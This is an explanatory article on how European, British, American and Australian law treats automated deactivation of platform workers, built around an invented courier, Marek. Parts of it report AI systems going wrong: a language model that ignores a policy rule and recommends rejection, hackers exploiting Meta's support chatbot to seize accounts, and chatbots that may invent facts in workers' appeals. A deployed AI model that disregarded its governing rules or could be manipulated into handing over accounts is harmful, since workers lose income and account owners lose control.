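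Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases, gives more detail from the drivers' side in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). Uber's employees made the decisions remotely in Kraków, and the company had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. The court found that their involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The ruling was about data protection and does not establish whether any driver committed fraud, though Worker Info Exchange calls them innocent.

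The case shows that a platform has to prove what its reviewers did. Written instructions to investigate carefully are weak evidence if nobody recorded whether the reviewers followed them, and a second signature adds little if neither reviewer examined the worker's case. An interview is not always sufficient or even necessary, but it lets the worker provide facts that the software lacks.

In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April ruling in the drivers' favour. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

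### When a score is already a decision

A platform might argue that its model only produces a score or recommendation and that a person decides. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and lenders used these scores to decide whether to give them credit.

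The court held that SCHUFA was making an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on its score. The national court said that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost every case. If the score had not counted as a decision, people might have been unable to find out how it was calculated, because the lender might have had no useful information about the calculation and SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing.

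The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score, a language model's recommended verdict or a rating from an outside identity-check company. If a platform nearly always removes the workers its supplier marks as high risk, the supplier may also be making automated decisions. The ruling concerned credit, so a court would have to consider how the platform and its supplier divide the work.

The court did not set a maximum rate at which reviewers may agree with a machine. A high rate can mean that the machine is usually right. But in the earlier example with a million accounts, only 48% of the 18,900 flags were correct, so reviewers who confirmed 95% of them would remove at least 8,955 honest workers. Such an audit result would be good evidence that the review was not meaningful, even if every reviewer had formal authority to disagree.

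In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, Metikoš (2023) cites European guidelines that require the reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. According to PPC Land, the March 2025 draft guidance from the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), adds that reviewers must use that authority when the case warrants it. This requires more than an override button, and the difference matters because reviewers in experiments often accepted a model's mistakes even though they were free to reject them. In separate advice on Article 22, the AP (2024) interprets "decision" broadly.

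A platform that wants to defend its reviews should therefore record which evidence each reviewer opened, whether they contacted the worker, how long they took and how often they reversed the automated decision. It should also be able to show that reviewers had the necessary training and were not penalized for reinstating workers.

### What counts as an explanation

The Amsterdam court also required Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers which factors they had considered in automated decisions and the relative weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Ola's systems included a "fraud probability score". Both companies argued that this disclosure would expose trade secrets, and Uber added that people could use the information to get around its fraud checks. The court accepted that trade secrets deserve some protection, but it did not accept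 that they justified withholding everything.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a woman was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court said that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, and suggested that a company could explain how a change in the data would have led to a different result.

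This is close to the faithfulness test of changing one fact and running the case again. It also creates a problem for platforms that send workers a language model's rationale without testing it, because the rationale may not describe what the system actually did. Platforms should therefore test the rationale before sending it, at least when a worker is to be permanently deactivated.

The court said that a company claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Dutch regulator's draft of April 2026 also covers the limits of trade secrecy and the difference between explaining a system in general and explaining one decision. A platform may have good reason to conceal the exact number of cancelled trips that triggers a flag, but it has less reason to conceal that cancelled trips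 were the problem.

The Amsterdam court granted an explanation only for solely automated decisions, so a platform that adds a meaningful human review may no longer have to explain the software that started the case. Metikoš criticises this result because an algorithm can have a crucial influence even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which in 2020 ordered an explanation in a case that was not fully automated.

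A worker can ask for a copy of the personal data in their file. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a risk score and a rationale about a courier should count as the courier's personal data. A platform may withhold parts if disclosing them would harm other people's rights.

### Marek's case in the Netherlands

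Marek, the invented courier with a new phone, lives in Ohio, where none of these European rules protect him. Suppose instead that he had moved between two Dutch cities. The legal result would depend on what the platform did with his risk score of 87 and the language model's verdict:

| What the platform does | How the European tests would probably apply |
|---|---|
| Software asks for a brighter selfie while Marek keeps working | No significant decision yet |
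| Software suspends him as soon as the score reaches 87 | Solely automated, like Uber's fraud suspensions |
| The model writes "Reject" and software closes the account | Solely automated, however good the rationale is |
| Two reviewers read the rationale and confirm it without opening the file | Probably solely automated, as in the Amsterdam case |
| A reviewer with power to reinstate him opens the receipt, checks the phone records and asks for a new selfie before deciding | Meaningful human involvement |

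In the original example, the platform automatically suspended Marek before the language model read his file, so the model's sensible "Escalate" verdict came too late to prevent the suspension. To comply, the platform could have let him keep working while it asked for another selfie, or had a reviewer decide whether his case was urgent enough to suspend him.

If the decision was solely automated, Marek would also be entitled to an explanation. "We detected suspicious activity" is too vague because it doesn't tell him which data mattered. The platform could instead write, "We suspended you because you started using a new phone in a new city within three days. If your selfie had clearly matched your profile photograph, we would have left your account open." The platform can check that the second sentence is true by adding a clear, matching selfie to the file and rerunning the whole process,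 including the risk score and the suspension rule. If the software still suspends him, the platform needs to give him a different explanation.

### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024, the EU adopted a stricter law for platform workers, the Platform Work Directive. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, including the self-employed, but not people who sell goods online. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reported in late August that this process was still under way.

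Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms cannot use the GDPR's exceptions for consent and contracts to avoid this requirement. The people who oversee automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection should reduce the pressure on reviewers to reject workers as the safer choice.

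Article 11 deals with reasons and review:

- The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day on which the suspension or termination takes effect.
- The worker can ask the platform to review the decision and must receive a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks.
- If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions.

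These duties cover decisions that an automated system supported as well as those it took, so a platform can't avoid giving reasons by adding a reviewer. This largely closes the gap that Metikoš identified. But the directive does not prevent a language model from drafting those reasons. If the reviewer decides only after reading the draft, the text may give the model's argument for removal rather than the reviewer's own reasons. It would be safer for reviewers to write down their main reasons before reading the draft.

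The directive also bans platforms from identifying workers by comparing their biometric data with other people's in a database. A platform can still compare a courier's selfie with that courier's own profile photograph. The ban appears to cover searching every worker's face for duplicate accounts, so it would prevent the false matches that such searches produce.

EU directives generally don't create duties for private companies until a country puts them into national law, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline could not simply sue a private platform for breaking Article 10. But the GDPR applies directly, and national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

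### Proposed and postponed EU rules

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. According to PPC Land, these would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. In August 2026, PPC Land described the law as still "in flux" and suggested that the proposed text would have changed the analysis of Uber's case.

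The change could make it easier to argue that automating suspensions like Uber's is necessary for the contract. But it would make less difference to couriers and drivers once their country has implemented the Platform Work Directive, which requires a human decision in any case. Online sellers stand to lose more protection because the directive doesn't cover them.

The EU's AI Act will add further duties for high-risk AI systems, which include those intended to make decisions about ending work-related contracts or to monitor workers' behaviour. A language model that recommends deactivations would probably count as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, which might include summarising a file, but it never exempts systems that profile people.

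Companies that use high-risk systems will have to keep the systems' logs and assign competent people to oversee them. The systems' design must help those people stay aware that they may rely on the systems too much. Workers will also be able to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even when a person made it. However, the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that manage workers, so they won't help anyone a platform removes before then.

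### Britain, the United States and Australia

Britain has moved in the opposite direction from the Platform Work Directive. In 2023 Worker Info Exchange warned that a bill before Parliament would remove the protections drivers had just used against Uber. That bill lapsed, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change by replacing Article 22 in British law. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, which could matter when a decision depends on a face check.

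The British rules still distinguish real from token human involvement. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. This should make it harder for a platform to rely on a reviewer who simply accepts a risk score. The important difference from the directive is that a British platform may remove the worker first and have a person review the decision afterwards.

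The United States has no general federal equivalent. Washington State's appeals process for ride-hailing drivers excludes accusations of wilful fraud. Colorado requires ride-hailing companies to have a deactivation policy that lets drivers challenge a decision. California's Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, requires app companies to specify in the contract when they can remove a driver and to provide an appeal.

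California's privacy regulator has also adopted rules on automated decisions about work, including the suspension of independent contractors. Companies must follow them from January 2027. The rules don't cover a system if the person making the decision knows how to interpret its output, considers that output with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. These conditions are similar to the European ones, but the California rules allow automated removal without such a person as long as the company gives workers notice and other rights.

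Seattle's ordinance for app-based workers, such as couriers, goes further than most American rules. It requires 14 days' notice, a fair investigation and human review. A company can skip the notice for egregious misconduct, which can include fraud.

Australia lets workers challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal. They must have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months, earn less than a set limit and apply within 21 days. Under the same law, a suspension of up to seven business days is not unfair if the platform reasonably believes that the worker acted fraudulently. By contrast, the European regulator's view of Uber's suspensions implies that a short suspension can be unlawful if no person was involved.

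| Rules | Who is covered | Notice | Reasons | Human decision | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone subject to a significant, solely automated decision | The company must disclose that it makes such decisions | Meaningful information about the logic | Required unless an exception applies, and then available on request | Complaint to a regulator, court action, compensation |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, including the self-employed | By the day the decision takes effect | Written | Always required for suspension or removal | Review within two weeks, then correction or compensation |
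| United Kingdom | Anyone subject to a significant, solely automated decision | Information about the decision | Information about the decision | Usually available afterwards, on request | Challenge to the company, complaint to the regulator, court action |
| Seattle | App-based workers, such as couriers | 14 days, except for egregious misconduct | Written | Human review required | Challenge to the company, city enforcement, court action |
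| Australia | Regular platform workers after six months | Normally before deactivation, under a national code | Normally with the notice | Access to a human representative | The tribunal can order reactivation and lost pay |

In Cleveland, Marek would have none of the protections in the table. If the platform rejected him, he would have to rely on his contract and whatever appeal the company chose to offer.

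## What makes an appeal work, and who answers for a wrong verdict?

An appeal can correct a mistake if the worker knows what the accusation is, can answer it with new evidence, and reaches someone with the power to restore the account. Many workers don't know what they are accused of. Work-Bites quotes a report on New York drivers which found that companies often cited vague "customer complaints" and withheld key details. *Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a drivers' group in California sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it failed to provide the appeals process that Proposition 22 requires.

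Suppose Marek's platform acted on the worse of his two possible verdicts. The model wrote "Reject", a reviewer confirmed it, and Marek lost his account.

### Telling Marek what he is accused of

Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people, including platform executives and union organisers. They criticise one-line "policy violation" banners without evidence, and appeals that workers can find only after several taps. They propose a "Deactivation Card" instead. Their mock-up, for a courier suspended after a failed selfie check, shows the policy clause, the order number, the time of the selfie and the selfie itself, with sensitive details blurred where necessary. The same screen has an appeal button, a deadline, a list of what to send, the name of the agent handling the case and a date for the decision.

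For Marek, the two kinds of notice might look like this:

| | Generic notice | Notice with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | "Policy violation" | Someone else used your account on 3 March (rule P1) |
| Evidence | None | A new phone in Columbus at 11.15 am; a selfie from that day (attached), too dark for our software to match |
| How to answer | "Contact support" | Send a selfie in good light and anything that explains the new phone and city |
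| Who decides | Not stated | A named reviewer who had no part in the first decision |
| Deadlines | None | 30 days to appeal, 14 days for our answer |

Filling in the second notice might have prevented the mistake, because Rule P2 accepts only two kinds of evidence of account sharing. Anyone who tried to enter one of them would have seen that the file contained neither.

Evidence also lets a worker refute a simple error at once. One courier in the Indian study said that he had sent a selfie in the company T-shirt, and the platform penalised him for not wearing it. If the notice had included the photograph, he could have pointed to the shirt. (Another worker said that a friend sometimes used his account and the selfie check never noticed.)

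The card is only a design, and Kumar and Narayanan did not test whether it helps honest workers or teaches fraudsters anything. The mock-up gives the courier 48 hours to appeal, which is too short for someone who has to get a document from a government office. It also describes earnings as "unaffected" by a 72-hour suspension, which can only refer to money the courier has already earned.

### What a platform can reasonably keep secret

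Platforms have good reason to withhold some details. If Marek's notice revealed that the system flags any account with a new phone and a new city within three days, people who rent out their accounts would wait until the fourth day. If a notice gave the time of a trip, a driver might work out which customer complained. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues note that platforms cite privacy and trade secrets when they restrict access to data.

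Secrecy gives platforms limited protection, because fraudsters can learn from which of their accounts survive. Suppose a platform removes drivers who cancel too many trips, and the limit is a secret number from 1 to 128. A gang with spare accounts could find it in seven tests, since each test halves the remaining range, while an honest driver with one account can't experiment. The gang would have much more trouble if it didn't know which of several dozen signals had caused the removals, so that is the information most worth protecting.

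To answer the accusation, Marek needs to know what he supposedly did and what evidence the platform relied on. He doesn't need the formula for the risk score. A platform can often keep the reason for the flag secret if it bases the verdict on something else. For example, if a new phone triggers a selfie check and the selfie clearly shows another man, the notice can include the selfie and leave out the phone. This works only if the phone played no part in the verdict. In Marek's case the phone did play a part, so leaving it out would mislead him.

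Some evidence is harder to disclose, such as a customer's statement or a link to a fraud ring that the police are still investigating. The platform could give the whole file to an independent reviewer, who would keep it confidential and give Marek a summary. That would at least stop a platform from using confidentiality to hide a lack of evidence. EU law already has a similar arrangement for disputed trade secrets.

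However, an independent reviewer doesn't know what Marek knows. If the confidential file showed his account at an unfamiliar address, the reviewer might find that suspicious, while Marek would recognise the address as his sister's. The summary therefore has to be specific enough for him to explain the evidence. If the platform can't safely disclose even that much, it shouldn't use the evidence to remove him permanently.

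A platform can publish its rules without revealing how it catches people who break them. Seattle requires large delivery apps to set and communicate clear policies on when they will remove workers, according to the City of Seattle's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026). Uber and Instacart argued that the law unconstitutionally regulated their speech, but a divided federal appeals court disagreed in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Lose Appeal to Block Seattle Gig Worker Law* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law regulates conduct, and that any speech it did regulate would be commercial speech, which has weaker protection. The companies had asked the court to block the law while their case continued, so the ruling was not a final judgment on whether the law is constitutional.

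### A new reviewer and a deadline

Marek replies with a brighter selfie and the receipt for his phone. Someone other than the person who confirmed the rejection should read his reply, and should look at the evidence before seeing the first verdict or the reasons given for it. This reviewer also needs to be able to call the phone shop and to restore the account without permission from the first reviewer's manager.

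Written replies are harder for some workers than for others. An organiser with Drivers Union Oregon told Walk-Morris that appealing through an app is particularly difficult for drivers who speak English as a second language. Lyft says it calls drivers as part of its investigation and emails those it can't reach, who can then request a call or send documents. A call could also help Marek, who may not realise that the date on his receipt matters until somebody asks.

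The Indian workers valued chat support for urgent problems during a delivery, such as trouble reaching a customer. For penalties and deactivations, they wanted to speak to a person and have a time limit. One said his former platform's chatbot "does not listen to or understand our issues". Chatbots could collect documents and tell workers when to expect an answer, if they can pass the case to a person who decides it.

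A deadline is of little use if nothing happens when the platform misses it, because the worker then bears the whole cost of the delay. If Marek's platform hasn't decided within 14 days, it could let him work again or start paying him his average earnings. If passengers might be in danger, it could keep his account closed and pay him while it finishes investigating.

Washington State's system for ride-hailing drivers has several of these features. Drivers Union interviews the driver, collects documents and asks the company for its reasons. If the two sides can't settle, the case can go to a panel that includes a neutral third party acceptable to both. The panel can make binding decisions and award back pay. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (2023) calls the process a fair and timely way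 to appeal. But the state excludes allegations of deliberate fraud, so a driver whom Uber accused of sharing an account might not be able to use it.

### Calculating the lost pay

Reinstatement alone would still leave Marek without weeks of income. Seattle's former ordinance for ride-hailing drivers had a rule for calculating compensation, and Drivers Union still uses the same method:

lost pay = (earnings in the 84 days before removal ÷ 84) × days removed

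Suppose the rule covered Marek, who had earned $8,400 in those 84 days, or $100 a day. If he got his account back after 77 days, the median wait for Seattle drivers who sought help, the platform would owe him $7,700 plus 12% interest. Simple annual interest on the whole sum for 77 days would add about $195, for a total of about $7,895. A flat 12% would add $924 instead, so the two sides should agree on the method beforehand.

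If the platform neither provides earnings records nor accepts the worker's, the rule sets a standard amount of $200 a day, which rises with inflation. Marek would then receive $15,400 before interest, twice his real loss. This gives the platform a good reason to produce records only for workers who earn less than $200 a day.

The average can also be unfair to someone who recently took time off. If Marek had been ill for four of the 12 weeks and earned $700 in each of the other eight, his daily average would drop to about $67 and his compensation to $5,133. A longer reference period would reduce this problem.

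### Automating the calculation with FareShare

Before FareShare, Drivers Union staff photographed the weekly earnings on each driver's phone and typed the numbers into a spreadsheet. Drivers who were completely locked out of the app couldn't open their earnings statements. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues spent six months designing FareShare with the union. A driver now signs in to Uber or Lyft through the data company Argyle, which copies the trip history. A lawyer then enters the dates of the deactivation, and FareShare produces a report for negotiations or arbitration.

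| | By hand | With FareShare |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting earnings from the driver | 20–25 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Preparing the report | 2–3 hours | About 2 minutes |

These times exclude the 2 to 24 hour wait for the data. Staff also kept taking screenshots as extra evidence, so they saved less time in practice than the table suggests.

During the three-month trial, which began at the end of December 2024, 122 users connected 178 accounts. The data from 35 of these accounts, about 20%, never arrived. Most of the failures involved Uber accounts and came from errors at Argyle that neither the union nor the researchers could fix. Lawyers sometimes stopped using the tool for a case after repeated failures.

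Trust was also a problem for a tool that helps drivers challenge deactivations, because connecting an account to it can create a login that looks suspicious. Uber sometimes emailed drivers a security warning when they connected their accounts, and one driver in Seattle who learned of a login from Chicago feared losing access to the app. The worry was reasonable, since Gregory Hardin said Uber had objected to a login from his new phone.

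Drivers also had to agree explicitly to share their data with the union. Some missed the button, and others found the university's consent form intimidating. Organisers wanted sharing to be the default, explained in person by staff the drivers trusted. Default sharing would have recovered some of the missing data, but it would have given drivers who feared retaliation less control over who saw their records.

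The trial shows that the tool can save time, but it didn't measure whether drivers won more cases or more money. The union says that since the laws took effect, over 1,400 drivers have regained their accounts and drivers have received about $3.5 million. Most of these results predate FareShare. The money averages roughly $2,500 per reinstated driver, or less than two weeks at $200 a day, though some drivers probably received nothing and others much more.

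### Appeals drafted with ChatGPT

Workers without a union or a lawyer have started asking chatbots for help. Tech Times UK's *Gig Workers Turn to ChatGPT to Fight Uber and Instacart Account Deactivations* (2026) recounts two cases that Business Insider reported. In one, Uber removed a Tennessee driver without a clear explanation. He consulted chatbots, then wrote a letter that cited his contract and requested arbitration. On a chatbot's suggestion, he addressed it to Uber's chief executive. About a week later he could use his account again. "I followed AI, and I guess it worked," he said, though there is no proof that the letter was the reason.

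The second worker, an Instacart shopper, was still fighting his deactivation. Instacart said he had not followed the correct route for a delivery. He used ChatGPT to prepare evidence reports and estimate his lost wages. Neither case is known to have involved a fraud accusation or a language model on the company's side. Uber says it evaluates claims using "data and facts", no matter how workers submit them.

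Robert Bruno, a professor of labour relations, told Business Insider that AI gives workers a way to defend themselves when they can't afford a good lawyer, but warned that a chatbot can't simply produce a persuasive argument suited to a particular arbitrator. Errors in AI-written legal briefs can damage a worker's credibility. Marek told the platform that his phone broke, so if a chatbot wrote that somebody had stolen it, the reviewer could reasonably ask which story was true. Marek should give the chatbot his notice and documents, then check every factual claim in the draft against them.

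A chatbot might help workers most with the language of their appeals. If a platform's model judges workers differently because of their dialect or imperfect English, a worker can ask another model to rewrite the appeal in standard English. Fraudsters can do this too, so a platform that scores explanations for coherence might be scoring the chatbot's writing. Reviewers will have to rely more on receipts, photographs and phone calls than on how convincing an appeal sounds.

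Human representatives can still do things a chatbot can't, such as demanding a company's file or questioning its witnesses. Walk-Morris reports that a law Illinois passed in August 2026 will give ride-hailing drivers a path to union representation when they contest a deactivation.

### Automated bans and appeals at Meta

Meta's handling of social media accounts shows what can happen when a company automates both enforcement and support. These aren't driving or delivery accounts, but some people need them for business. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged "fraud and deception". Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she couldn't request another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which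 summarises a New York Times investigation.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. Meta says people already review appeals, and its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts as an example of work its experts handle. But The Next Web describes Hanson's appeal as automated, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether Meta followed its stated policy in her case.

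Users' complaints about chatbots don't show whether a human reviewed their cases. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that a Toronto woman who lost her accounts could reach only AI chatbots. Someone at Meta might still have reviewed her case, but a reviewer who never speaks to her may miss what only she could explain.

Meta defends its new moderation tools by saying they make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. If staff would have made 1,000 mistakes on a set of cases, the tools would make 870. That is an improvement, but the users affected by those 870 mistakes still need a working appeal. The 13% figure also doesn't show how Meta identified mistakes, how many there were, or whether the tools are as accurate on account bans as on individual posts.

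The company also says that its older tools banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had only recently begun testing enforcement tools built on large language models. The five bans are therefore not evidence against the newer tools, but they are still evidence about Meta's appeals, which have to correct mistakes by every tool.

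Meta expects its newer systems to detect combinations of changes that people miss. Its post announcing an AI support assistant and new enforcement tools (Meta, 2026) describes an account takeover that AI detected from a new location, a new password and profile edits. An honest person who moves house and updates an old account could make the same changes. Platforms need to be able to reverse a mistaken takeover finding quickly once the owner proves who they are.

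They also need to protect the appeal process. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. A chatbot that can restore an account to its owner might also give it to a thief, so it needs reliable proof of identity. But demanding more proof doesn't always help the real owner. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, sent Meta identity documents after hackers seized her accounts, but made no progress until the New York Times intervened. The Chicago driver with a genuine licence also recovered her Uber account only after a television station called.

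Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, has raised "due process concerns" about how Meta handles bans (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). Later in 2026, Meta wrongly restricted accounts belonging to a protest coalition, a Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula, and each time blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*).

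### Who answers for the mistake?

Meta blamed its systems, while Uber blamed human reviewers for the mistakes in Chicago. Either explanation can be true without revealing who could have prevented the mistake. Suppose that Marek lost his account like this:

1. The identity-check supplier's software couldn't read his dark selfie and returned "no result".
2. The platform's own software recorded anything other than a match as "failed".
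3. The language model read "failed", ignored rule P2 and wrote "Reject".
4. A reviewer with a target of 200 cases a day confirmed the verdict in 40 seconds without opening the selfie.

Each party controlled something, and each can truthfully deny responsibility for part of what happened:

| Party | What it controls | What it can truthfully disclaim | What it can't disclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The policy, the file, the choice and testing of models, reviewers' targets, the account | Building the face-matching software or the language model | Using them to remove Marek |
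| Identity-check supplier | How its software compares faces, what results it returns, what it tells clients about errors | The platform's decision to treat "no result" as a failure | Wrong matches, or known weaknesses it concealed |
| Model provider | Training, safeguards, information about known weaknesses, when old versions disappear | Writing the policy, choosing the evidence, or deciding what "Reject" would trigger | Misleading claims about what the model can do |
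| Reviewer | Which evidence to open, whether to ask questions, the final click | The target, the design of the screen, any limits on their authority | Skipping evidence they had time to read |

In this example the supplier did nothing wrong. The platform recorded its answer incorrectly, and the model then made a separate mistake by ignoring the policy. The reviewer could have caught both errors by opening the file, but a target of 200 cases in an eight-hour day allows less than two and a half minutes for each. Several changes could have saved Marek's account, so dividing the blame into percentages would be somewhat arbitrary.

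Marek shouldn't have to work out which company is responsible before he gets his account back. He may not know who the supplier or model provider is. His contract is with the platform, which closed the account, has his file and can restore his access. The platform should correct the mistake and pay him first, then seek money from the supplier or model provider if its contract with them allows it.

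Disciplining the reviewer would also leave most of the problem unsolved. The next reviewer would face the same target, and the software would still record "no result" as "failed". Individual responsibility makes more sense if reviewers had enough time and authority but ignored the evidence, or if they falsely recorded that they had checked it.

Sometimes a platform can't undo the whole mistake by itself. If a supplier wrongly lists Marek's licence as forged and shares that result with several clients, an apology from one platform won't help him with the others. The supplier has to correct its own record and notify everyone who received it. Likewise, a platform that has rejected an account through Stripe must ask Stripe to reverse the rejection.

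### The record needed to reconstruct a verdict

Nobody can trace Marek's case in this way unless the platform kept a record of what happened at each step. At a minimum, the record should include:

| What to keep | What it could show in Marek's case |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including the original selfie and the supplier's exact answer | Whether "failed" came from the supplier or the platform |
| The policy text in force that day | Whether rule P2 already existed |
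| The model's exact version and settings | Which system an investigator needs to test |
| The full prompt | Whether the platform left out P2 or encouraged rejection |
| The complete output, with a log of any searches or other actions | What the model wrote, and whether it did the checks it mentioned |
| The reviewer's actions and decision | Whether anyone opened the selfie or the receipt |
| The time spent | Whether the reviewer could have read the file |

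The original output matters even if the platform can still run the same model, because a new run might produce "Escalate" and wrongly suggest that the system had worked. Running the case 20 times would show whether the rejection was a rare error or the model's usual answer.

Review time alone is also ambiguous, because a reviewer might leave a file open during lunch or need only 20 seconds to recognise a clear match. The time is much more useful alongside a log of the evidence the reviewer opened. If a reviewer spent 40 seconds on a case and never opened the selfie, that is strong evidence of a careless review, whatever the reviewer's reason.

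Keeping the case file creates a privacy problem because it contains faces, locations and messages. In Kumar and Narayanan's mock-up of an app's privacy settings, the app stores selfies for 90 days. Drivers in Seattle waited a median of 77 days, and cases that go to arbitration could take longer, so the platform might delete the decisive photograph before anyone examined it. An appeal should automatically pause deletion of that case's file and restrict who can open it.

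The platform's record may also be incomplete or wrong. In one case, a company excluded a trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the union's lawyers used location data from FareShare to show that it belonged in the calculation. Workers can keep some evidence of their own, and the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights* (2025) gives tips on how. They should save their earnings statements and messages before any deactivation, because they may lose access to them afterward.
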